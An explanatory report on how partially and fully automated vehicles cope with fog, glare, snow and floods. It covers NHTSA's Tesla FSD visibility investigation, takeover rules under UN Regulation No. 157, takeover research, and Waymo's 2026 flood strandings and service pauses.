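Most of the evidence about Level 2 on public roads in poor visibility comes from another NHTSA investigation, into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. FSD steers, accelerates and brakes on city streets as well as motorways. Despite its name, it is a Level 2 feature, and the driver must supervise it constantly.

The case began on 17 October 2024, after Tesla had reported four crashes under a standing federal order. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), each crash occurred after a car with FSD engaged entered an area where conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust reduced visibility. One of the cars struck and killed a pedestrian, and another crash involved a reported injury.

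By March 2026 NHTSA had identified nine crashes, and on March 18 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis of an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. According to *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* (Chakraborty, 2026), the agency must take this step before it can seek a recall.

The alleged defect is in the software meant to detect when the cameras' visibility is too poor. Tesla began removing radar from its sensing in mid-2021 and added a "degradation detection" system to cars that relied on cameras alone. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) found that, in the crashes it covered, this system had missed common conditions that impaired the cameras or had alerted the driver only immediately before impact. Tesla's answers also revealed further crashes in similar conditions, in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it, so a driver relying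 on the car's display might have thought the road was empty.

Tesla started work on an update to the detection system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported a fatal crash from November 2023. Tesla's own analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. In April 2025, Tesla told investors that a technique it calls direct photon counting eliminates the degradation caused by glare. NHTSA considered this claim when it decided to continue the investigation.

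NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent to Tesla in July, raises the possibility that the drivers in the nine crashes did not know either that conditions had impaired FSD or that they were responsible for intervening. A 2024 software update had changed the colour of the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA asked Tesla why it had made these changes and what it knew about their effect on drivers' ability to respond.

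The agency also asked what Tesla had done to reduce false detections and needless braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes had made the system miss more real hazards. Designers of higher-level systems face the same trade-off when they set weather thresholds. At Level 2, drivers also learn to ignore an alert that sounds in every patch of low sun.

The investigation is narrower than "bad weather" because NHTSA limits its definition of reduced visibility to conditions that the car cannot clear. The letter notes that wipers may deal with general rain and headlights with darkness. The main concerns are fog, dust and glare, and glare is often worst in clear weather.

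A count of nine crashes also doesn't show how often FSD fails in these conditions. NHTSA has asked for the monthly mileage in each driving mode, which would help to relate the crashes to the distance driven. The true count may be higher, because Tesla described limitations in its data that NHTSA thinks could have led to under-reporting. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported on new federal filings in November, but redactions limited what the public could learn about the crashes.

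Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the questions, including those on the individual crashes and on alerts to drivers. By early December, news outlets had reported neither a recall nor the end of the investigation, and the defect remains an allegation.

### Why supervision is a weak fallback

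A car at 110 km/h covers about 61 m during a two-second glance away from the road. Stopping from that speed takes about another 68 m on good dry asphalt, even if the driver brakes the instant they look up. In fog, the obstacle may not be visible from that far away.

Glances like this become more tempting as a feature improves. People are poor at watching for rare events, and each uneventful journey gives a driver another reason to trust the car. Researchers call the result automation complacency, as Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) explains. A driver who has to correct a feature every nine minutes gets regular practice. If the feature needs correcting only once a year, it makes far fewer mistakes, but the driver is less likely to catch each one. Whether the roads become safer overall depends on which effect is larger, and crash counts without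 mileage cannot show that.

*Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021) tracked this change in everyday driving. Ten of the volunteers drove a Volvo with a Level 2 feature for a month. They were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel, at the end of the month as at the start. Ten drivers are too few for a precise estimate, but the increase fits the theory.

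A test-track study suggests that looking at the road is not enough either. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) had people supervise a car that drove almost perfectly for 30 minutes. Then the vehicle in front changed lanes, revealing a stationary car or a rubbish bag, and the automation did not respond. Of 76 drivers, 21 hit the object while looking straight at it, although the researchers had explicitly told some of them about the system's limits. Many of those who crashed had apparently expected the car to deal with the obstacle.

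Neither study was designed to test bad weather or a failed component. Poor visibility would probably make slow reactions more dangerous, because a driver has less time to respond to an obstacle that emerges from fog than to one in plain view. But heavy rain is an obvious sign of danger, and some drivers will pay closer attention or switch the feature off. Researchers would need to test both effects together to know which is stronger.

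Trust formed in fine weather is a particular problem, because a driver learns very little from a year of faultless dry commutes about how the car behaves in fog. Marketing can make the problem worse. NHTSA's letter quotes a post in which Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", and another in which Elon Musk, its chief executive, wrote that it "can operate in all conditions". NHTSA asked Tesla whether these statements match what the system can do.

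### How much driver monitoring helps

Manufacturers deal with inattention mainly by monitoring the driver. Older systems check for a hand on the steering wheel by sensing touch or the slight force a hand applies. Newer ones use an infrared camera to track the driver's head and eyes. If the driver seems inattentive, the car displays a reminder, then adds sounds or vibration, and may finally slow down or lock the driver out of the feature.

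Reminders change drivers' behaviour. In the test-track study, they kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, reported similar results in 2024. It studied 14 people who drove a Tesla with Autopilot, an older Level 2 feature, for a month. The drivers triggered 3,858 warnings in just over 12,000 miles and usually responded within about three seconds. Over the month, warnings that escalated beyond the first stage became 64% less common.

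The drivers had clearly learned how the system required them to respond. They may have become more attentive, or they may have learned to nudge the wheel in time and return to what they were doing. A sensor on the steering wheel cannot distinguish between the two. An eye-tracking camera is better at detecting inattention, but it would not have flagged the 21 drivers who crashed on the test track, since they were looking in the right direction.

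The quality of monitoring also varies widely. When IIHS rated the safeguards of 14 partial automation systems in March 2024, it judged 11 poor, two marginal, one acceptable and none good. The ratings covered how well each system checked the driver's eyes and hands, how it escalated its alerts, and what it did if the driver did not respond. Euro NCAP assesses similar points in Europe. Its protocol for Level 2 features, *Assisted Driving*, has sections on driver monitoring and system failure.

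In October 2026, a Tesla in California drove through a closed section of motorway marked with cones and flares and hit a parked police car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD engaged, but according to Digital Trends, they had not confirmed that FSD was active. If the driver's account is right, the car's driver monitoring failed to wake him or stop the car in time.

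A good monitoring system has to tolerate short glances away from the road, since drivers need to check mirrors and instruments. European rules on distraction warnings in new cars allow a driver to look down for 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or more before the warning has to sound. At 110 km/h, the car travels about 107 m in that time. A manufacturer could set a shorter limit for rain or fog, but the car would have to detect that visibility had fallen, which Tesla's system allegedly failed to do.

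## Can a Level 3 driver take over in time?

At Level 3, the person in the driver's seat can watch a film until the car alerts them to take over. They then have to assess the road and take control, perhaps in snow or with a failed sensor. SAE International leaves the length of the handover to be determined by experiment, but regulators had to set a figure and chose ten seconds.

The ten-second rule comes from *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), the main international regulation for approving Level 3 cars. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. The regulation took effect in January 2021, and United Nations treaty records list 57 parties to it. The early text (*UN Regulation No. 157*, 2022) covered only passenger cars at up to 60 km/h. An amendment in 2022 added buses and lorries,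 and another, in force since January 2023, raised the limit to 130 km/h and allowed automated lane changes. GlobalAutoRegs lists a later supplement as adopted, so some details may have changed.

### From the first alert to a standstill

The regulation's term for a request to intervene is "transition demand". How early the request has to come depends on the reason for it. For a foreseeable event, such as the driver's motorway exit, the system must leave enough time to stop the car before the exit even if nobody responds. For an unplanned event, such as bad weather, missing lane markings, roadworks or a fallen load, the system only has to issue the request once it detects the event. A fault that prevents the system from meeting the regulation requires an immediate request.

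The table follows a car that holds a steady 130 km/h while its driver ignores the request.

| Time since the request | Distance travelled | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 m | Shows a visual warning with sound, vibration or both, and stops any film on its built-in screens |
| 4 s at the latest | 144 m | Escalates the warning and adds vibration |
| 10 s at the earliest | 361 m | Starts the minimal risk manoeuvre and switches on the hazard lights |
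| About 19 s | 524 m | Comes to a standstill, if it brakes at 4 m/s² |

The system normally has to wait ten seconds before it starts to stop the car, and the hazard may be much less than ten seconds away. In the meantime the system keeps driving and may slow down, but it is not allowed to stop unless the situation requires it, for instance if something is blocking the road.

A driver can take over by steering, or by braking or accelerating with a hand on the wheel. Pressing the brake without holding the wheel slows the car but leaves the system on. After a takeover request, taking hold of the wheel is enough if the car confirms that the driver is attentive, for example by checking that they are looking mainly at the road ahead or at the mirrors.

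The driver then has to steer and control the speed without help. The regulation forbids an automatic switch to Level 2 assistance, although the car may fade out its steering corrections. Emergency braking and stability control stay on. While it is driving, the system has to manage the lights, wipers and demister, so that the driver does not take over behind a misted windscreen.

If nobody responds, the system has to stop the car wherever the risk is lowest, such as on the hard shoulder. A system approved for use above 60 km/h must be able to change lanes to get there, but may stop the car in its lane if traffic, weather or a fault makes changing lanes too dangerous. The car then stays there with its hazard lights on until somebody drives it away, and the driver has to restart it before using the system again.

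A takeover depends on a driver who can respond, so the car monitors signs such as blinking, head movements and use of the controls. It can treat the driver as available for up to 30 seconds based on earlier signs, and can then give warnings for another 15 seconds before it must issue a takeover request. In the worst case, a driver who falls asleep could go 45 seconds without a request and 55 seconds before the car starts to stop, by which point a car at 130 km/h would have travelled about 2 km. These are the longest delays the rules allow, and a good system should react sooner.

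### When a failure leaves no time

The ten-second wait does not apply to severe failures, such as a burst tyre, failed brakes, a loss of power or the failure of an essential computer. In such cases, the system may begin the minimal risk manoeuvre immediately and brake harder than usual. It may no longer be able to meet the regulation's other requirements, but it must still aim for a safe handover. A driver looking at a phone may therefore feel a tyre burst, hear the alarm and feel the car brake at almost the same time.

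Losing a single sensor does not count as a severe failure unless something else also makes the system unsafe. The car immediately asks the driver to take over and keeps driving with its remaining sensors while the driver responds. Manufacturers must declare which failures lead to an immediate stop, and the approval process assesses whether their handover strategies work.

The car has to record why it asked the driver to take over, but cyberattack is not one of the listed reasons. The regulation deals with cyberattacks through a separate security approval, and a later section covers how people respond to them.

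### Ten seconds and a fog bank

A car covers 264 m in ten seconds at 95 km/h and 361 m at 130 km/h. If the system detects a fog bank 100 m ahead, a car travelling at 130 km/h reaches it in 2.8 seconds, before the rules require the warning to escalate. If the driver did not respond and the car kept its speed, it would travel another 261 m in the fog before the ten seconds were up.

Better sensors would help, but the regulation does not require the car to detect objects ten seconds ahead. The table compares the distances with the minimum range at which the system must detect objects in front of it.

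| Speed | Distance in 10 s | Further distance to stop at 4 m/s² | Required detection range | Time to cover that range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 35 m | 46 m | 2.8 s |
| 95 km/h | 264 m | 87 m | 83 m | 3.1 s |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 163 m | 150 m | 4.2 s |

At the two higher speeds, the required range is roughly the distance a car needs to stop when braking at 5 m/s² after a half-second delay. This range allows the system to brake for a stationary car without the driver, as it must be able to do, but it does not give a person enough time to put down a laptop and assess the weather. Fog is also harder to detect from a distance than a car, because it has no solid surface and may show up only when the sensors start to lose the objects behind it.

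The system must therefore respond to fog first by slowing down. United Nations rules require it to match its speed to its actual detection range and the braking that the road allows. If fog cuts the range to 50 m, that speed is 70 km/h. Braking from 130 to 70 km/h at 5 m/s² takes about 93 m, so a car that reacted instantly would barely slow down enough before reaching fog 100 m away. Any harder braking would count as an emergency manoeuvre, and the driver behind might not expect it.

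Slippery roads reduce the safe speed even in clear air. On packed snow with a friction coefficient of 0.2, a car with its full 150 m detection range must drive at about 84 km/h or less to stop within that distance, allowing the same half-second delay. A system that measured visibility well but mistook packed snow for wet asphalt would drive much too fast.

The system needs information from beyond its own sensors to hand over control before the car reaches fog. A report from a vehicle 2 km ahead would give a car at 130 km/h about 55 seconds, enough to issue the request in clear air and still stop if the driver didn't respond. The designer could also treat forecast fog as a foreseeable event, like the motorway exit, and end automated driving well before the affected stretch. Drivers would then sometimes have to take over when no fog appeared.

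### What does it mean to have taken over?

Most experiments measure the time from the takeover request until the driver steers, brakes or presses a button. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) pooled the results of 129 studies in *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving*. Average times were typically a few seconds, well within the ten-second wait. People took longer if they had been holding a device or doing a visual task. They were faster if they had already practised a takeover in the same experiment or if the request came with sound or vibration.

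Drivers also took over faster when the situation was more urgent, so short takeover times partly reflect how little time the experimenters allowed. It is hard to tell from averages how long the slowest drivers take, and they are the most likely to crash.

Drivers take much longer to steer well than to put their hands on the wheel. In *Transition to Manual* (2014), Merat, Jamson and colleagues switched off the automation in a driving simulator and recorded how people drove afterwards. Drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their position in the lane, during which a car at 130 km/h travels well over a kilometre. They could steer before then, but less steadily, which matters more on a narrow, snow-covered lane than on an empty, dry motorway.

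In *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025) examined the speed and the quality of takeovers separately. In a simulator in Delft, 57 people each took over nine times on a motorway with a 100 km/h limit. The request came seven seconds before the car would have reached a crash ahead, and they had to change lanes to avoid it. Before each request they did a memory task of varying difficulty. Traffic ranged from none to 20 vehicles per kilometre. The researchers analysed 466 takeovers using eye tracking, vehicle data and the drivers' own ratings.

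Drivers who were more aware of the situation responded faster, especially in their reflexive reactions. How well they took over depended more on their spare capacity, the difference between what a driver can do and what the task demands. A driver may therefore understand at once why the car has issued a takeover request and still struggle to find a gap in dense traffic.

The drivers rated their capacity after each takeover, so some may have rated it highly because the manoeuvre had gone well. Each request also came 30 to 60 seconds into the drive, and they knew to expect it. Someone who has been reading for half an hour on a real motorway would probably do worse.

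Regulation No. 157 accepts a hand on the wheel and a gaze towards the road as evidence that the driver is ready. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which both signs were only weakly related to a safe takeover. Even with physiological and other measurements, the quality of control is hard to predict. In one study the paper cites, a system that used such measurements to classify the first three seconds of control as good or bad had an F1 score (which penalises both misses and false alarms) of only 64%.

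Their own approach simulates the driver. The simulated driver misjudges distances, gives extra weight to objects that approach quickly, and acts after a short delay. As the real driver steers and brakes, the software adjusts these three effects to match and predicts whether the next few moments will be dangerous. In a test with 41 people, using a vehicle linked to simulated traffic, it identified more of the hazardous takeovers, and did so earlier, than a version that did not adapt to the driver. A car could use this prediction to keep helping someone who has taken over badly, instead of withdrawing its help as soon as they grip the wheel.

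The hazard may matter more than what the driver was doing beforehand. In *When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026), people in a simulator had to take over because of either a pedestrian or a crash ahead, after doing nothing else, holding a conversation or doing a memory task. Pedestrians led to longer and more variable manoeuvres than the crash did, while the extra tasks had smaller effects on how people controlled the car. Pedestrians should be rare on the roads where Regulation No. 157 applies. But if a moving hazard is harder to handle than a stationary one, an obstacle half hidden by fog may be harder still, and banning phones would not remove that difficulty.

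### Bad weather and failures without an alert

These experiments mostly tested drivers in good visibility, although bad weather is one of the main reasons a Level 3 system needs a driver. *Investigation of Older Driver's Takeover Performance in Highly Automated Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions* (Li, Blythe and colleagues, 2018) is an exception. It tested 76 people in a simulator. Snow and fog lengthened reaction times and made takeovers worse, and older drivers took longer to respond than younger ones.

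This fits the idea of spare capacity. Fog makes driving more demanding just when the driver is least prepared, because the driver has to search for faint shapes and judge distances with fewer cues. Simulators may also understate the difficulty of ice. A fixed-base simulator, such as the one in Delft, does not move, so a driver cannot feel the car begin to slide.

A failure without an alert is more dangerous because the driver has to notice it first. *Predicting Takeover Response to Silent Automated Vehicle Failures* (Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues, 2020) studied how people reacted when automated steering went wrong without warning. Their reaction times depended on how severe the failure was and how much mental work they were doing. A model based on the results predicted high rates of unsafe outcomes in plausible situations.

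A Level 3 driver who is watching a film would have even less chance of taking over in time. In the earlier example of a motorway bend, a car whose steering assistance stopped began to leave its lane after little more than a second, which is shorter than most takeover times even with an alert. Level 3 therefore depends on the system detecting its own faults, which is why Regulation No. 157 requires continuous self-checks. Takeover experiments can measure how badly people cope when those checks miss a fault, but not how often that will happen.

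### The cars that manufacturers have sold

Honda put the first Level 3 car on the market in March 2021, when it began leasing 100 Legend saloons in Japan. The system worked in motorway traffic jams, starting below about 30 km/h and continuing up to about 50 km/h. The Japanese transport ministry's approval excluded heavy rain, snow, dense fog and strong glare if they kept the system from recognising the road and nearby vehicles. Honda stopped making the Legend within about a year.

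Mercedes-Benz went further with Drive Pilot, offered on the S-Class and the electric EQS. It eventually worked at up to 95 km/h on German motorways, though with many restrictions, according to heise's *Mercedes S-Class Facelift*. In the United States, according to EVMagz, it was available on selected highways in California and parts of Nevada, in good weather and behind another vehicle. Drivers had ten seconds to resume control. Mercedes also fitted a wetness sensor in the wheel arch, because water thrown up by the tyre is a more direct sign of a wet road than rain on the windscreen.

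BMW's Personal Pilot L3, introduced in 2024 on the 7 Series, worked only on motorways at up to 60 km/h. It cost €6,000, according to electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026).

Mercedes shelved Drive Pilot, its Level 3 system, at the start of 2026, and the updated S-Class does not offer it. InsideEVs described it as the only certified Level 3 system in the United States, so its withdrawal left American buyers without one. In February, electrive reported, citing the trade paper Automobilwoche, that BMW planned to drop its own Level 3 system when it updated the 7 Series in late April.

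BMW and Mercedes replaced their Level 3 systems with Level 2 features, which work at higher speeds because the driver keeps watching the road. BMW's hands-free motorway assistant works at up to 130 km/h, and Business Motoring's *Mercedes-Benz starts hands-free motorway driving rollout* gives the same top speed for the Mercedes system. Bierenkoven's *I Tried Mercedes' New Hands-Free Driving Tech. It Nearly Drove Me Everywhere* (November 2026) reported that Mercedes had come to "regret" rushing Level 3, which was not what customers wanted at the time.

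China has moved in the other direction. In December 2025, its industry ministry granted the first conditional permits for two Level 3 models. A Changan Deepal could use its system in traffic jams in Chongqing at up to 50 km/h, and a BAIC Arcfox could do so on certain roads in Beijing at up to 80 km/h. The permits covered cars run by designated operators, not general sale to private buyers.

Other manufacturers are testing faster systems there. Fakti.bg's *Chinese automaker begins real-world Level 3 autonomous driving tests* describes road tests of the Stelato V8, a people carrier from BAIC and Huawei, at up to 120 km/h. The vehicle has 38 sensors, including four lidars. *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Volkswagen has begun testing in Hefei and aims for deliveries in 2027.

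Western manufacturers are also still pursuing Level 3. WardsAuto reports that Mercedes is developing a Level 3 system for speeds up to 81 mph (130 km/h). General Motors plans an "eyes-off" feature for the Cadillac Escalade IQ in 2028, according to Associated Press' *From ‘Hands-Free’ to ‘Eyes-Off’* (2026). An analyst quoted there expects buyers to pay more once they no longer have to watch the road. This commercial case for Level 3 is much stronger for a system that works at 130 km/h than for one limited to traffic jams.

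### Is an automatic stop enough?

Critics of Level 3 object that drivers can ignore the road with the manufacturer's approval, but then have to take over in conditions the system can't handle. Level 2 drivers must keep watching the road, although people do this poorly. The experiments support much of the critics' objection. People respond quickly to an alert but take longer to regain steady control, and fog or snow makes the task harder.

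Supporters reply that safety does not depend on the driver alone. The system works on roads without pedestrians or oncoming traffic, keeps driving after a takeover request, and stops the car if nobody responds. Designers can also restrict it to good weather, so most drivers will rarely face a sudden handover. On this view, the driver takes over mainly so that the car doesn't have to stop, and a slow response leads to an inconvenient stop instead of a crash.

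This defence works well in a traffic jam. At 60 km/h, the car needs only about 35 m to stop at the normal braking limit, and the vehicles behind it are moving slowly too. Stopping in the lane is a nuisance, but drivers in a jam expect stationary cars.

Automatic stopping is a much weaker safeguard at 130 km/h in fog. If the sensors are too impaired for a safe lane change, the car may have to stop in its lane. With 100 m of visibility, a driver approaching from behind at 110 km/h could hit the stopped car, because braking to a halt on dry asphalt would take about 114 m, assuming 1.5 seconds to react. A high-speed Level 3 car therefore needs to detect fog early and reach the hard shoulder while its sensors still work well, which brings its requirements close to those of Level 4.

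The automatic stop also protects only a driver who fails to respond. A startled driver who grips the wheel and looks ahead can pass the test for attentiveness within a second or two, and the system may then switch off before they understand the situation. After that, the car will not stop by itself just because the driver is confused. Emergency braking is still available, but it often relies on the same cameras and radar that the weather has impaired.

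## What do driverless services do in bad weather?

A Level 4 vehicle has to handle a storm by itself, but its operator can try to keep it out of the storm. Much of the human intervention in bad weather therefore happens away from the vehicle, sometimes before the rain starts. Staff and software monitor forecasts, close roads on the fleet's map, call vehicles back to depots and decide when to send them out again. A fleet manager who misjudges the weather can leave many cars on flooded streets, whereas a Level 3 driver who does so affects one car.

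The fullest public record is for Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, which was running paid driverless services in about a dozen American cities by spring 2026. Floods repeatedly interrupted those services during the rest of the year.

### From forecast to restart

A fleet can respond to the weather at several stages, and each has its own weakness.

| Stage | Time scale | Decision | Main weakness |
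|---|---|---|---|
| Setting limits | Weeks or months | Which weather and which roads the service accepts | Nobody can list every drain that might block |
| Forecast | Hours or days | Whether to shrink the fleet, close areas or cancel the service | The storm may arrive sooner, or be milder, than expected |
| Live conditions | Minutes | Whether to refuse new trips and recall vehicles | Vehicles already out need time and a dry route back |
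| The vehicle's own response | Seconds | Whether to slow down, go round, stop or ask for remote assistance | Depth is hard to judge, and a stopped vehicle may be standing in water |
| Recovery and restart | Hours or days | How to retrieve vehicles and when to reopen | Roads can stay flooded or icy after the sky clears |

The vehicles can supply some of the weather data. Waymo's *What's in the forecast* (2022) describes how its cars estimate visibility from their sensor data, including the drops on the sensors' windows. Engineers developed the estimate using dedicated visibility instruments. Waymo combined readings from many cars to map the fog as it moved over San Francisco, and used the map to guide its operations. Official weather stations are often at airports, and one on Mount Umunhum, south of the bay, is too high to observe most of the region's clouds. The cars also detected drizzle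 that the local weather radar missed.

This method suits fog better than floods. Every car that drives through a fog bank records it, but a flooded dip in the road may go unnoticed until a car reaches it. A fleet that returns to its depots also stops collecting data, so its managers need other information to decide when the streets are safe again.

In 2026, Waymo told AccuWeather that it monitored forecasts, official alerts and live weather. According to AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026), the cars can drive in heavy rain, but the company may pause service when rain is intense or flash flooding is possible. The statement doesn't include a rainfall rate or a probability of flooding that outsiders could check.

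### The car that saw the water

In early April 2026, an empty Waymo car became stranded in floodwater in San Antonio, Texas. On 20 April, another empty Waymo car drove into a flooded lane, and the current swept it into Salado Creek. Clayton (2026) reported in *Waymo set to return to San Antonio after flood incidents paused service* that neither incident injured anyone. Park police gave Waymo access to a creekside trail, and retrieving the second car took most of a day, according to the trade magazine Government Technology.

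*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US regulator NHTSA, describes a Waymo car that detected possibly impassable floodwater on a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) limit. The car slowed down but kept going. The report defines the defect as a risk that, on faster roads, the system may slow but not stop when it detects such water.

This was therefore a failure to act on what the sensors had found, and better sensors alone would not have prevented it. The cause field in the report is blank. One plausible explanation is that the car followed a rule to slow down for water rather than stop. Such a rule usually works, because most standing water is shallow and stopping for every puddle on a fast road risks a rear-end collision, but it is inadequate when the water is deep.

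On 24 April, Waymo's safety board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles with the company's fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems. Waymo owned all of them and had already applied an interim remedy on the day of the accident. The remedy narrowed the vehicles' operational design domain, using weather controls and map changes to keep them away from faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding.

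Waymo's interim restrictions made a car less likely to meet deep water on a fast road, but neither recall document says that Waymo had changed what the car would do once it reached such water. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) goes further than those documents, calling the interim measure a software update that addressed the issue. On 11 May, NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) recorded that the final remedy was still under development and required Waymo to describe it in an amended report.

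Clayton reported on 10 May that service in San Antonio should resume that week, but it was still suspended on 21 May, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. By then a storm in another city had tested the new restrictions.

### Atlanta floods before the warning

More than 2 inches (51 mm) of rain fell on Atlanta during the afternoon rush hour on 20 May. One weather station measured 4.27 inches (108 mm) in two hours, according to AccuWeather's *Multiple Waymos drive into Atlanta floodwaters, marking second incident in a month*. Debris clogged the storm drains, and water submerged several ordinary cars on the city's main motorway.

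An empty Waymo car got stuck on a flooded road. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car* reports Waymo's explanation that the National Weather Service had not yet issued a flash flood warning, watch or advisory, and that none of the company's internal triggers had taken effect. Waymo's extra restrictions were therefore not active when the car reached the water.

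The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported that its journalist Rachael Knudsen was in another Waymo during the storm. A trip that should have taken 20 minutes took two and a half hours because the car got stuck three times. It first tried to pull over for safety and entered a flooded church car park. Later it drove into a flooded road at normal speed, stopped for five to ten minutes, and got out by itself. Finally, under a bridge, it took the right-hand lane, where the water was deeper, while other cars were getting through on the left.

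The first of these stops is a problem for the idea of a minimal risk condition. Pulling off the road is usually the cautious choice, but in a flood the car park may be lower than the road, and even a dry parking place can become dangerous if the water is still rising. The vehicle therefore has to account for ground height as well as traffic when it chooses where to stop.

Knudsen said that a customer service agent twice reversed the car out of the water. Waymo denied that staff can drive its cars remotely and said that they only suggest manoeuvres and supply information (see the section on remote staff). The app first showed a 54-minute wait for roadside help, but an Uber with a human driver picked her up after about 20 minutes. Waymo said that only one of its cars in Atlanta needed recovery that day and that "a handful" of others were delayed.

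Waymo suspended its Atlanta service and soon did the same in Austin, Dallas and Houston. The company said it paused service in Texas because severe weather was forecast there, according to CBS News' *Waymo expands service pause affecting Atlanta to 4 Texas cities*. San Antonio was already closed and Nashville was added, bringing AccuWeather's count to six cities. Atlanta reopened on 27 May, a week after the storm, and The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported that passenger service had also resumed in the other cities.

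### San Francisco, before and after the rain

On 18 November, a storm dropped 58.7 mm of rain on central San Francisco, nearly 90% of the city's November average. Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026) reports that Waymo had tracked the storm for hours, reduced its fleet and kept in touch with local emergency managers. But at least five of its cars stopped on flooded streets, according to the mayor, Daniel Lurie.

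Waymo paused its whole Bay Area service at about 11 am, after some cars had stopped. One temporarily blocked traffic at a flooded junction beside the Panhandle park, and another stood disabled on Bayshore Boulevard, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*. The first car had stopped in the lane with the least water, which other drivers needed. Elsewhere in the city, a passenger spent half an hour in a stationary car before remote staff got it to the right-hand lane. Service resumed the next day.

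Waymo acted much earlier the next time. Five days later, at 4 am on Monday 23 November, it closed its Bay Area service ahead of forecast storms and unusually high "king" tides. Waymo cited the forecast and city officials' advice to avoid nonessential travel, according to WSB Radio's *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area ahead of stormy Thanksgiving* (2026). Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* reports that the company also said it wanted to keep roads clear for emergency crews. This was a practical concern because its stopped cars had blocked streets the week before.

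The city and the company had discussed the forecast for several days. By the time the pause began, forecasters expected less rain and wind than the mayor had first warned of, according to World Journal's *感恩節風暴逼近 Waymo暫停灣區服務*. The tides could still flood low roads even without rain.

The next pause came in Los Angeles on 1 December, as heavy rain flooded parts of the region. Waymo parked its robotaxis and told users that it would return when road conditions improved and the forecast looked clear, according to the Los Angeles Times' *As storm pounds L.A., businesses scramble to adapt* (2026).

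### When water rises faster than warnings

A fleet-wide pause protects the vehicles only if there is enough time to carry it out. If L is the time between the warning and the flood, D the time it takes to decide, and C the time the vehicles need to finish or abandon their trips and reach safe ground, then the operator needs

L > D + C.

If a decision takes five minutes and clearing the streets takes another 25, the warning has to come at least half an hour before the water arrives. In Atlanta, one car was stuck before any official warning came, so a faster decision after the warning could not have helped it.

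Streets can flood in less time than a taxi ride takes. Suppose rain falls at 54 mm an hour, the average rate at the Atlanta weather station, on one hectare of roofs and roads, and the drains are blocked, so all the water runs into a dip of 500 square metres. The hectare is 20 times as large as the dip, so 0.9 mm of rain a minute raises the water there by about 18 mm a minute. After about 17 minutes the water is 30 cm deep, enough to carry away a small car if it is moving. In practice the ground absorbs some rain and dips have sloping sides, but a car could still set off when its route is dry and arrive to find it impassable.

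Cars were stranded in San Francisco for a different reason. Waymo had hours of notice and had already withdrawn part of its fleet. This reduced the number of cars that could be stranded, but each remaining car faced the same flooded junctions. Waymo either expected the streets to stay passable or expected its cars to avoid the water, and it was wrong about at least five cars.

An operator can close the service earlier, but then it will sometimes close for storms that turn out to be mild. Official alerts are a convenient trigger because the agency issuing them has already weighed the evidence. KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather* reports that Waymo stopped its service there after a flash flood warning at Christmas 2025. But a county-wide warning gives little indication of whether a particular underpass will flood.

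Forecasts work best for dangers with a regular cause. Astronomers can calculate king tides years ahead, and an operator can look up which roads lie low enough to flood. It is much harder to predict which part of a city a summer downpour will hit. A burst water main cannot be forecast at all. Waymo did not answer when The Atlanta Journal-Constitution asked how a car would respond to one.

The vehicle therefore has to be the last safeguard. It needs to detect water, assume it is deep unless there is good evidence otherwise, and turn back while the road behind is still dry. This is difficult because its sensors cannot reliably measure the water's depth. Watching other cars would help, as it might have done under the bridge in Atlanta. Once a few cars have met water, software could close those streets to the rest of the fleet within seconds, much faster than a public alert.

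### Snow and ice

Waymo has long treated ice as a special case. Waymo (2019) opened an article on weather with a story in which a father asks his children how to drive on ice and they reply, "We don't!" The company had begun winter tests in Michigan in 2017. Its 2022 article described using data from the cars to make simulated weather more realistic. Simulation lets engineers repeat a rare storm many times, but the results depend on how well the model reproduces slush on a sensor or how a tyre behaves on ice.

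In September 2026, Waymo launched in Denver, where snow can fall from autumn to spring. In late November it was still testing its vehicles there in snow and other winter conditions, the Los Angeles Times reported. The newspaper also said the company's new taxi, the Ojai, was built to perform better in adverse conditions.

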